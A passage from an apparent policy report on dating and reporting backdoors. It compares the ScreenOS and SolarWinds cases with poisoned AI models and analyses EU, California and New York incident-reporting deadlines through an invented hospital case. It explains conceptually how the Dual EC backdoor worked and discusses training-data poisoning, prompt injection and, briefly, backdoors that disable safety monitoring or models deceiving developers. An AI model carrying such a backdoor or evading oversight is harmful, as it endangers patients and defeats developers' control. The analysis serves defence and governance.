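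Current rules produce few reports of near misses. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires developers to report them. Under the *Code of Practice*, a near miss can prompt a developer to reassess its safety framework, even if the near miss involved another company's similar model. But reports to the regulator include near misses only as background to a serious incident, so a poisoning attempt that the developer stopped completely would not appear in them.

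Voluntary reporting depends on trust. Wei and Heim contrast the US aviation scheme, which has received more than two million reports since 1975 and largely protects those who file them from punishment, with a railway scheme modelled on it that only 23 of 800 companies joined. AI developers might act more like the railway companies, because a useful report of a poisoning attempt would reveal something about where their training data come from, which they have been reluctant to disclose. They could reveal less by reporting only yearly totals for the poisoned data their filters caught, and describing individually the attempts that got past a filter or into a model's weights.

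## Case reports: backdoors found months or years after insertion

Customers of Juniper and SolarWinds unknowingly installed backdoored software that the companies had released. Juniper found one backdoor after more than three years and another after probably about 20 months, and SolarWinds learned of the one in its product after almost ten months. Neither case involves an AI model, but both left enough evidence to compare the dates that companies, investigators and politicians have used. Public accounts of compromised AI models are much less detailed.

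### Two backdoors in ScreenOS

ScreenOS was the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen devices, which combined a firewall with a VPN, a service that encrypts traffic between distant parts of a network. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, Worrall (2015) told Juniper's customers on 17 December 2015 that a recent internal code review had found "unauthorized code". The code contained two independent backdoors. One was a fixed password that gave anyone who knew it control of a device. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

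The decryption backdoor needed only a tiny change. A VPN depends on random numbers that outsiders cannot predict, and ScreenOS produced them with Dual EC, an algorithm that uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. In each round, the algorithm multiplies both points by a secret number, s. The output comes from sQ, and the next secret number comes from sP. Someone who chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d, could multiply the output point by d to get d × sQ = sP, which reveals the next secret number. They could then calculate every later output, including the numbers that protect a VPN connection.

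According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, which reconstructs the case from dozens of ScreenOS versions, the attacker replaced Juniper's Q and presumably knew the d that matched the new one. The output looked exactly as random as before, so nobody could have found the change by testing a device from outside. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that models can also have backdoors that such testing can't find. Juniper could find the ScreenOS backdoor because it could read the source code.

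The altered Q first appeared in a release of August 2012. The password came later, but accounts differ on when. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* dates the first release containing it, version 6.3.0r17, to April 2013. Ullrich's *Infocon Yellow* (2015), which lists release dates for the whole series, gives April 2014. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, searched old versions for the password and suggested late 2013, but it could not obtain two of the versions it needed. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the hackers changed Q in 2012 and returned in 2014 to add the password, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation. April 2014 is probably right, since it fits Bloomberg's account and the order of the other releases.

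| Dating rule | Date | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | By August 2012 (decryption) and by April 2014 (password) | 2 |
| Activation | Unknown for both | None that anyone can date |
| Discovery | Shortly before 17 December 2015; Juniper gave no exact date | 1 |
| Disclosure | 17 December 2015 | 1 |

Juniper's changes in October 2008 could count as a third insertion. That month it added Dual EC and made other changes that exposed the generator's raw output, so anyone who knew the d for Juniper's own Q could already have decrypted traffic. As far as outside researchers know, Juniper's engineers made these changes themselves, and nobody has shown that anyone knew that d. Juniper's first repair in 2015 restored the old Q, which removed the attacker's change but left the older weakness in place. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, promised a release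 without Dual EC for the first half of 2016, so it is also debatable when the compromise ended.

### Why nobody can date the use of the ScreenOS backdoors

At the time of the announcement, Juniper had received no reports that anyone had exploited either backdoor. For the decryption backdoor, the lack of reports is very weak evidence that nobody used it. CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015) repeats a warning from Juniper: "There is no way to detect that this vulnerability was exploited."

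Activation has no clear meaning here, because the device handles every connection in the same way, whether or not anyone is listening, and the attacker decrypts the traffic on another computer. One could say that the backdoor was active from the first connection in 2012, or that each decrypted conversation was a separate activation, in which case nobody will ever be able to count them. A language model backdoor that leaked information through normal-looking answers would raise the same problem.

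The password backdoor has a clearer trigger, but its use is also hard to trace. Ullrich warned that a login with the password would look like any other login. A skilled intruder could also delete the record. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team, therefore recommended in *TR-42* treating logs as unreliable unless the customer had sent copies to a central system.

The first attempts to use the backdoor that have a known date came after the disclosure. Outside researchers published the password on 20 December 2015, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *First Exploit Attempts For Juniper Backdoor Against Honeypot* (2015) recorded people trying it that day on a decoy made to look like a NetScreen device. The decoy did not run ScreenOS, so it had no backdoor to activate. At least some of the attempts probably came from researchers.

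Almost ten years later, on 2 October 2025, CISA added the password backdoor to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST's *CVE-2015-7755*, the official US entry for the flaw, records the listing but does not include the date of the exploitation or identify who was responsible. It may have been someone who read the password online. The case could now be entered in a database that dates incidents by activation, but the date would have to be left blank. Bloomberg found in 2021 that no victim other than Juniper had come to light.

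Juniper had warning signs much earlier. According to Bloomberg, it noticed both intrusions, in 2012 and 2014, but thought they were unrelated attempts to steal trade secrets. In 2012 its investigators learned that the hackers had copied ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. They did not realise that the hackers had come back soon afterwards and altered the code on the server that prepared new releases. Juniper reported the intrusions to the FBI and the Defense Department but played down their significance. If the first sign of trouble counted as discovery, the discovery date would be 2012, when nobody at Juniper knew that customers were at risk.

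Records made after the disclosure can also be misleading. Juniper first gave the same range of affected versions for both backdoors, then corrected the range for the password backdoor on 20 December 2015. The description in NIST's entry still has the original range, and anyone who used it to date the password backdoor's insertion would be about 20 months too early.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the system that turns Orion's source code into the finished product and used it to add a backdoor called SUNBURST. SolarWinds then signed the finished files as usual. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* explains that the backdoor therefore carried a valid digital signature, which helped it escape notice.

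SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the backdoor's insertion to 20 February 2020. Customers received the tampered updates between March and June, and in June the attackers removed SUNBURST from SolarWinds' own systems. For the next six months, an inspection of the company's build system would not have found the backdoor, although customers were still running the tampered versions. SolarWinds learned of the attack from others on 12 December, 296 days after the insertion. The public learned of it the next day, according to Unit 42, a security company's research team.

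| Dating rule | Date | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 20 February 2020 | 1, or one for each tampered release |
| Activation | A separate date on each network, none before March 2020 | Fewer than 100, or about 109 |
| Discovery | 12 December 2020 for SolarWinds | 1, or one for each customer that found a compromise |
| Disclosure | 13 December 2020 | 1 |

As with ScreenOS, people had seen signs earlier. SolarWinds reviewed its customer support records and found two cases that may have involved SUNBURST. It had investigated one with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the backdoor. The other came in only in November 2020. Neither case was a discovery, but recording both would help show how long the company took to understand what it was seeing.

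As early as October 2019, according to Microsoft, the SolarWinds attackers were testing whether they could add code, using empty pieces of code that did nothing. SolarWinds agrees that the Orion release of that month seems to contain such a test. The compromise therefore began in October 2019 if any unauthorised change to a product counts, but in February 2020 if the product must contain a working backdoor. An AI developer would face the same choice if an attacker first planted a harmless phrase in a model to see whether poisoned text got through.

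The estimated date of the original break-in also changed during the investigation. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* gives 4 September 2019, the date of the earliest suspicious activity known in January 2021. By May, TechTarget reported, SolarWinds had concluded that the attackers had access nine months before their test, or around January 2019. Anyone who recorded the start of the intrusion in the first weeks of the investigation would have had to move it back by about eight months, although the dates of insertion and discovery did not change.

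### Eighteen thousand customers or fewer than a hundred

The best-known figure about SolarWinds, 18,000 customers, measures exposure, based on records of how many customers downloaded the tampered versions. In *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, SolarWinds complained that news reports had used it as the number of customers hacked, which the company put at fewer than 100. So at most about one in 180 downloads led to a break-in through the SUNBURST backdoor. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* adds that many customers either never installed the update or ran it on isolated networks where the backdoor could not contact the attackers.

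The US government made a similar distinction. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with other agencies in January, called about 18,000 customers "affected" and said that follow-on activity had compromised a much smaller number. In February, a White House official put the compromises at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (HSToday). Initial reports had put the number at more than 250 organisations (SecurityWeek). The government's total of about 109 may be higher than SolarWinds' because it includes victims the same attackers reached by other routes. Bloomberg describes the attackers as using "the backdoor and other methods".

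Counting by tampered release gives another number, which depends on whether versions are listed separately. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* originally had a single line for two Orion versions that contained the same altered file. In January 2021 CISA gave each version its own line, so a count based on that list would have risen by one, although no one had discovered another tampered version.

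The number of downloads would be an even less reliable measure of harm for a backdoored model. SolarWinds' attackers chose which networks to exploit and left most customers' copies dormant. A poisoned model's trigger may turn up by chance, in which case the number of activations depends on what users type. If the developer in the invented case supplied its model to 300 hospitals, version B would count as one incident by insertion and one by activation, with 300 hospitals exposed. Each further hospital where the trigger appeared would add to the activations without changing the number of insertions or exposed hospitals.

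### Which dates people used

The ScreenOS case is usually dated from its announcement in 2015. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) referred to its 2015 disclosure and blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", but gave no date for the insertion. The official identifiers of both flaws also contain the year 2015. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* traces how the weakness came about, so it starts its history in 2008.

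*Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks of SolarWinds*, from Representative Lynch's office, quotes a letter in which members of Congress refer to Juniper's "2015 public disclosure" but to the compromise of government agencies through SolarWinds "in 2020". The obvious explanation for the difference is that SolarWinds had known victims and Juniper did not. When nobody can say who was harmed or when, the disclosure is the only public event with a firm date.

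The choice of date matters more for ScreenOS than for SolarWinds. SolarWinds' insertion, discovery and disclosure all fall in 2020, so a yearly chart would look the same under any of those rules. ScreenOS would move from 2012 to 2015 if the chart used discovery or disclosure instead of insertion, and it would become two incidents instead of one if the chart counted insertions. Two cases are too few to establish a custom, but they suggest that the public would remember version A of the invented case by the date of its announcement and version B by the date of the patient's injury.

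### AI models found compromised after release

Reports of malicious or poisoned AI can describe attacks that don't involve the model's training. Three kinds of attack need separate records because they take effect at different times and have different remedies.

| Where the attack is | When it acts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Program code inside the model's file | When someone loads the file | Delete the file, or save the weights in a format that cannot hold code |
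| Text that a working AI agent reads | When the agent reads it | Remove the text or block access to it |
| The model's weights | When the trigger appears | Withdraw or retrain the model |

MITRE's entry on malicious models at Hugging Face belongs in the top row. Some common model file formats can include code that runs when the file is opened. The model's weights may be clean, and a malware scanner has a fair chance of finding the code. Loading the file is enough to start the attack, so it doesn't stay dormant for long on a victim's machine. Such a file is closer to an infected email attachment than to a poisoned model, and including it in statistics on model backdoors would make them seem to be discovered sooner than they are.

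*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) deals mostly with the middle row. It lists several recent flaws in AI assistants and points out that an attacker can plant instructions in material an agent consults during a task. People sometimes call this poisoning too, but it happens while the model is in use and leaves the weights unchanged.

The public record contains very little evidence from real attacks for the bottom row. The released models known to have backdoors in their weights include *Gaperon* and the three in Jane Street's contest, but their makers planted those backdoors themselves and told people about them. These models provide no figure for time to discovery because their makers knew about the backdoors from the start.

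Pustozerova and colleagues write that research on attacking AI is extensive but that there are "relatively few documented operational incidents". They attribute this to attackers preferring cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers. This is an informed judgement, not a count. Two of the paper's 25 authors wrote it with contributions from the rest, and they do not necessarily all agree with every part. The studies they cite on attackers' preferences date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Putting a poisoned model on a public site would also be tampering with suppliers, so a preference for these methods does not rule it out.

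Text planted online is especially hard to trace into a released model. The Pravda network's claims, for example, may have reached chatbots only through web search. To prove that such text created a backdoor, an investigator would have to show that it was online before the developer collected its training data, that the developer trained on it, and that the model shows the behaviour with web search switched off. An outsider can check when the text was online and often how the model behaves without search. Usually only the developer can check whether the text was in the training data, and the developer may no longer have a complete copy of that data.

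### How long ordinary intrusions stay hidden

Security companies have much better figures for ordinary break-ins. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, covers the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the time an intruder went undetected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Dwell time averaged 393 days in cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment.

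| Case | Time undetected |
|---|---|
| Mandiant, all intrusions (median) | 14 days |
| Mandiant, espionage (median) | 122 days |
| Invented case | 177 days |
| SolarWinds, from insertion | 296 days |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM (average) | 393 days |
| ScreenOS password, to disclosure | About 20 months |
| ScreenOS decryption, to disclosure | About 40 months |

The median of 14 days is a poor estimate for a backdoor in a model, mainly because most intruders have to log in, copy files and move between computers, and each step may set off an alarm. A dormant backdoor does none of this. Many intruders also reveal themselves. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker. The share was 44% in ransomware cases, since an extortionist has to make contact to be paid. Someone who has poisoned a model and is waiting for the trigger has good reason to stay hidden.

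The figures also depend on which cases reach Mandiant. It attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to more espionage and more North Korean workers hired under false identities, so the median can change without any company getting worse at detection. The figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found, and the share not found is probably larger for model backdoors, which few organisations look for.

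BRICKSTORM is the closest comparison. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that long-term intruders favour equipment such as VPN devices and routers, which usually cannot run security monitoring software. NetScreen devices were of this kind. Similarly, no standard tool monitors a model's weights for changes in meaning. However, intruders use the continuing access that BRICKSTORM gives them. Investigators can also recognise the program once someone has described it, whereas finding one backdoored model does not show an auditor what to look for in the next.

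Evidence also disappears during long delays. Mandiant warns that many organisations delete logs after 90 days, so when they discover a long intrusion, they can no longer see how it began. In version B of the invented case, the developer searches the logs 85 days after the patient's injury, so it would have found the activation even if it kept logs for only 90 days. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires logs from some AI systems to be kept for at least six months, which would also have been long enough. If the delay had been as long as Juniper's, neither period would have been enough, and the developer could not have told version B from version A.

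## Legal texts: which event starts the reporting clock

The main European and American rules all start the reporting clock on the day a company learns something, which in the invented case cannot be before October, although the backdoor enters the model on 1 May and injures a patient on 15 August. The rules differ in what the company has to learn. California and New York generally require a report only once somebody has died or been injured, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require one for a backdoor that nobody has used.

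### What the company has to know

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed timetable. A developer that signs it agrees to report within two days if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights or other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident", so it hasn't started if the developer knows of the harm but has no reason to connect it with its model. Suspecting the model's involvement "with reasonable likelihood" is enough to start it, even without proof. Signing is voluntary, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the AI Act requires developers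 of these models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The reporting section does not explain what counts as discovering. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay its deadline by delaying its determination. The section does not include the words "whichever comes first", so a developer might argue that it can wait for the later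 date, but that reading would make the second trigger pointless.

Both state laws cover only developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use such a model or build on someone else's. The hospital would not have to report to either state. The firm also warns that the federal government may challenge both laws, so they might be changed or struck down before the dates in the invented case.

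In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put them on the market, to report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a provider must report immediately, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

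The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU. Once a manufacturer becomes aware of a severe incident that affects a product's security, it has 72 hours to report it. It must also send an early warning within 24 hours, and these duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to *Severe incident having an impact on the security of a product*.

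An audit tool's flag alone would rarely start any of these reporting clocks, because most flags in a large scan of mostly clean models are false positives.

### The deadlines in the invented case

The table applies three of these periods to every date that might start a clock, including dates that no current rule uses.

| Clock starts on | 72 hours end | 5 days end | 15 days end |
|---|---|---|---|
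| 1 May (insertion) | 4 May | 6 May | 16 May |
| 15 August (activation, version B only) | 18 August | 20 August | 30 August |
| 4 October (flag) | 7 October | 9 October | 19 October |
| 25 October (discovery) | 28 October | 30 October | 9 November |
| 8 November (log search, version B only) | 11 November | 13 November | 23 November |

Starting the reporting clock at insertion would be unworkable. Even the 15-day deadline would fall on 16 May, 141 days before the audit tool flagged the model, so every developer with a dormant backdoor would be in breach before it could know about the backdoor. Starting the clock at activation has the same problem, because the 15-day deadline would fall five weeks before the tool flagged the model.

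Whether the report is due in October or November affects what it can contain. If the 15 days run from the flag, the report is due on 19 October, when the engineers have not yet confirmed anything. Counting from the confirmation moves the deadline to 9 November, one day after the log search, so the developer could just about include the injury. A report due 72 hours after the confirmation would have to leave it out. The choice of event also moves the deadline more than the length of the period does, since starting from the log search instead of the flag adds 35 days, while switching from 72 hours to 15 days adds 12.

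Small differences in wording could move the deadlines further apart. Suppose the hospital had complained in September that the model recommended a strange dose shortly before a patient was hurt, and the engineers reproduced that recommendation on 25 October. They would then have good reason to suspect that the backdoor caused the injury. New York's 72 hours would probably start that day and end on 28 October. The Code's 15 days would also start that day and end on 9 November. In California, the developer could argue that it had discovered only a possibility, and that its 15 days began with the log search and ended on 23 November.

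### What the states require if nobody is hurt

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) treats unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, has the same condition. So in version A, neither state requires a report under this heading, even after the engineers confirm that the model contains a backdoor that could kill someone.

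In version B, the modification becomes a critical safety incident on 15 August, but the developer does not know this until 8 November. The report is then due by 11 November in New York and by 23 November in California. Under this part of the definition, the duty to report arises when activation injures somebody, and the deadline runs from the discovery of the injury. An activation that only leaked the hospital's records would not qualify.

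It is debatable whether poisoned web pages modify a model's weights without authorisation. The developer chose the training data and ran the training, so in one sense it authorised every change to the weights. But nobody authorised the outsider to decide what the model would learn, and the result is the same as if an intruder had edited the weights directly, which would clearly be unauthorised. Even if the changes count as authorised, the developer might still have to report version B, because both laws also cover "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A model that follows a stranger's hidden instruction is arguably out of its developer's control.

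Two other parts of the definition are unlikely to cover version A. One applies to harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. A backdoor designed to switch off safety monitoring might qualify, but only if it acted outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A backdoor that has acted only in the auditors' tests would probably not qualify.

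The states' emergency rule has the same gap. A developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority once it learns that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. In version A there is no critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the 24 hours never start, however dangerous the backdoor is. In version B, the 24 hours could start on 8 November if other hospitals were still running the model and the trigger was likely to recur. The rule is meant for imminent danger, but it applies most clearly after the first patient has been hurt.

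An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, had a broader test. It covered "safety incidents" that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included unauthorised access to a model's weights and the critical failure of controls, including controls on who could modify the model. Under that definition, Version A might have been reportable on discovery if the developer could see that the backdoor raised the risk of mass harm. The present definition requires more certainty about harm and gives the state less warning. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's new office add reporting requirements by rule, but it is unclear whether the office could extend the definition itself.

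### The European rules for an unused backdoor

A signatory of the Code probably would not have to report version A, because the Code adopts the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The argument for reporting is that poisoned training could count as a "serious cybersecurity breach", the category with the five-day limit. The Code's examples of such breaches are cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from secure storage. Tampering with the weights would be a natural addition, since such lists are incomplete according to the Code's glossary. A cautious developer could report by 30 October anyway, because a report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

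Version B clearly requires a report under the Code if the injury is serious. The developer has until 23 November, or 18 November if the patient has died. If the backdoor caused the injury by running an attacker's script on the hospital's computers, that would also be a cyberattack, and the developer would have only until 13 November.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most likely of these laws to cover version A. It treats an incident as severe if it has led to, or "is capable of leading to", malicious code entering or running in a product or a user's systems. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested, which makes an agent fetch and run a stranger's script, fits this description even if no one has used it. The early warning would be due on 26 October and the fuller notification on 28 October, whether or not the log search later found an injury.

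A backdoor that recommends a wrong dose is harder to classify, because no malicious code runs. The Act's other test covers incidents capable of weakening a product's ability to protect the integrity of important data or functions. Recommending doses is surely an important function in a hospital, but lawyers would have to decide whether the backdoor weakens the product's ability to protect that function or only makes the function unreliable.

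The Act's explanatory recitals exempt vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing from mandatory notification, and the developer might argue that this covers a backdoor its own auditors found. But the recitals also describe a severe incident as one that affects how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains a product, in a way that could increase the risk to users. Poisoned training fits this description. The examples in *Severe incident having an impact on the security of a product* include an attack on a supplier's software tool that the manufacturer uses to build its products, which is quite close to an attack through training data.

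The objection would be stronger if the engineers did not yet know whether an attacker had planted the behaviour or the model had learned it by accident. The developer could then claim that it became aware of an incident only when it traced the behaviour to the poisoned pages.

The Act exempts products that EU medical-device law covers, though these may not include a general-purpose model that a hospital uses. It applies to products on the EU market, and a model that customers reach only through a cloud service may fall outside it. Where the Act does apply, the manufacturer has to inform affected users as well as the authorities, so the hospital in version A would receive a warning. New York's reporting section does not require one.

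| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice* | Probably no report, otherwise 30 October | 23 November for a serious injury, 18 November for a death |
| California | No report | 23 November |
| New York | No report | 11 November |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 28 October if the backdoor can run malicious code | 28 October on the same condition |

The table is based on three assumptions: each rule covers the developer and its model, both states treat poisoning as an unauthorised modification, and nobody suspected the injury before the log search.

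### Article 73 and its changed start dates

The table omits Article 73 because its role in 2027 is uncertain. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

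Pustozerova and colleagues describe a reporting duty that takes effect before the main requirements for the systems it covers. The log search on 8 November 2027 falls 24 days before the earlier of the new dates for those requirements. A regulator could argue that the provider already owes a report, because the EU did not postpone Article 73. The provider could reply that a duty about high-risk systems has little to apply to until the rules for those systems take effect. A cautious provider would report by 23 November.

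If the hospital's software was a medical device, the patient's injury probably wouldn't have to be reported under Article 73, even after 2028. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 limits reports to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so the injury would normally go through the medical-device system instead. If the software was not a medical device, Article 73 would cover the injury only if it was serious. The Commission's draft guidance counts injuries that require or prolong a hospital stay as serious. It also accepts indirect causes, such as an incorrect analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

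The draft guidance limits those causes to intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A nurse who accidentally typed the trigger during normal use would meet that condition. An attacker who typed it deliberately might not, which would oddly make the accidental activation reportable but not the malicious one. A provider that knew about the backdoor could hardly rely on this exclusion, because it could easily foresee the misuse.

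The postponement also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explain. The AI Office would then receive reports about both the model and the company's systems built on it, which should make it easier to connect an injury with a backdoor.

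### Which date goes on the form

A deadline counted from knowledge does not determine the date of the incident itself. Reports in California and New York must include "the date of the critical safety incident", a phrase neither state defines. It ordinarily means the day the incident occurred, which excludes 25 October, when the engineers discovered the backdoor. For version B, that day could be 1 May, when the weights were modified, or 15 August, when the injury made it a critical safety incident. The August date is better, because the developer had nothing to report until then.

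The Code requires developers to report the start and end dates of a serious incident, "or best approximations thereof". Approximate dates are useful for poisoned training, where the backdoor may have formed weeks before the run ended. The developer must also describe the chain of events that led to the incident, so a developer that gave 15 August as the start could still mention 1 May and the pages posted on 1 February. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission's form for these reports follows the Code's list of required information.

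The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the start, end and detection dates, and for the day the manufacturer became aware that the incident was reportable. For version B, a developer could enter 15 August as the start, 25 October for detection and 8 November for awareness. A regulator could then see that the developer took 14 days after detecting the backdoor to link it to the injury. A Californian report containing only 15 August would not show this delay unless the developer added it to the description.

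Under the Code, a developer may put several similar serious incidents into one report if they occur within the reporting period. The developer could therefore report two injuries at different hospitals to the AI Office together, but would need to report injuries several months apart separately.

### Do these clocks reward not looking?

After confirming the backdoor on 25 October, the developer in version B could withdraw and repair the model without searching its logs. It would then not discover any injury recorded there, and California's 15 days might never start. Searching would protect patients and might clear the developer, but it could also bring a deadline, an investigation and a lawsuit, which gives the developer an incentive not to search. Developers have a similar incentive not to scan their models for backdoors, because a developer that never scans will have no flags to investigate.

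Higher fines do not remove a company's incentive to avoid looking for incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). These fines give a company a strong reason to report an incident it knows about, but they also discourage it from looking for incidents it does not know about, unless the law also punishes the failure to look.

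New York's reasonable-belief test partly answers the objection, because once the developer has the hospital's complaint and the engineers' matching result, it cannot avoid the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But the clock still depends on the developer "learning facts", not on what a careful developer would have learned. If nobody had complained or searched the logs, the developer in version B would know only that a backdoor existed, and that alone does not justify a belief that it had injured someone.

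Monitoring duties address the problem more directly. Signatories of the Code agree to look for information about serious incidents in police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. A signatory that confirmed a backdoor but refused to check its own logs would struggle to show that it was tracking serious incidents. Under a requirement published by the New York State Senate, large developers' safety frameworks must also cover how the developers identify critical safety incidents and protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification. The requirement applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million and leaves them considerable freedom over methods, so a framework could satisfy it without including regular scans for backdoors.

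Staged reporting makes it easier for developers to investigate early, though it does not compel them to. A provider can send an incomplete first report under Article 73, and developers in California and New York can amend theirs. The Commission's draft form has a category for a final report concluding that the incident was not reportable. The developer could file on 28 October, search its logs, and then close the matter in version A or add the injury in version B. Under the Code, it would have to update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

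Legal protection can also help. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. California and New York exempt the reports from their public-records laws, which should reduce the fear of bad publicity but also keeps the reports out of public incident databases. Developers can still be sued over the injury itself, which is probably the larger worry.

The developer also cannot count on being the only one to investigate. California accepts reports from the public through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and New York will have a similar channel. The hospital has its own record of 15 August, an outside researcher might find the trigger, and an employee might talk. These possibilities make it riskier for the developer to stay ignorant, but mainly when people notice the injury. A slightly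 wrong dose would be unlikely to be reported if doctors mistook its effects for an ordinary complication.

The objection is therefore strong against California's wording and weaker against New York's, and none of the replies fully answers it. The Cyber Resilience Act has the most promising design, because its clock can start before anyone knows of harm. A developer that notified the authorities on 28 October would have to send a final report within a month, describing the incident's severity and impact in detail. It could hardly do that without searching the logs. Developers would still have an incentive not to scan for backdoors, which only a duty to scan would remove.

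This argument is about incentives, since there is little experience with the laws so far. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027 about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York will do so from 2028. Those reports might show how many incidents developers disclose, but not how many they avoided discovering. Measuring the delay between discovery and report would also require a discovery date, which neither state's form has to include.

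### Evidence that disappears before the clock starts

A developer that is willing to investigate may find that the logs have been deleted. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up slowly. The EU has also postponed the logging rules, so in 2027 the developer in the invented case might not even have to keep logs for six months.

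According to a recital in the Code, relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of a serious incident, so developers need to keep track of it beforehand. Signatories keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years, but this does not clearly cover every conversation a hospital had with the model before anyone suspected a problem.

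Repairs can destroy evidence too. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering an AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples of such changes. In version B, a serious incident has existed since 15 August, but on 25 October the developer has no reason to think so. If it retrained the model on a cleaned copy of the data and deleted the original data, it could break this rule without knowing it applied. The safer course is to withdraw the model at once and keep the poisoned data, the old weights and the logs until the search is complete.

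If logs are kept for only six months, the entry for 15 August 2027 could be deleted on 15 February 2028. In the invented case, the developer finds it 99 days before that date. If discovery had taken 296 days from insertion, as it did at SolarWinds, the engineers would have confirmed the backdoor on 21 February 2028, six days after the entry could have been deleted. The developer would then see no difference between version B and version A, and neither California's reporting clock nor New York's would start, unless the hospital had kept its own record and connected it with the model.

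## Practice in other fields: how hidden faults are dated and reported

The reporting deadlines for AI are new, but regulators, insurers and courts have dealt with hidden faults for decades, and they use different dates for different purposes. In version A of the invented case, US nuclear rules would date the fault to 1 May if the evidence were good, but count the reporting deadline from October. US medical device rules would probably require a report even though the backdoor has hurt nobody, while a liability insurer would have nothing to pay. Limitation law, which sets how long people have to sue, would start one time limit in October and another at the model's release on 1 June.

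### Nuclear plants: dating a fault that a test reveals

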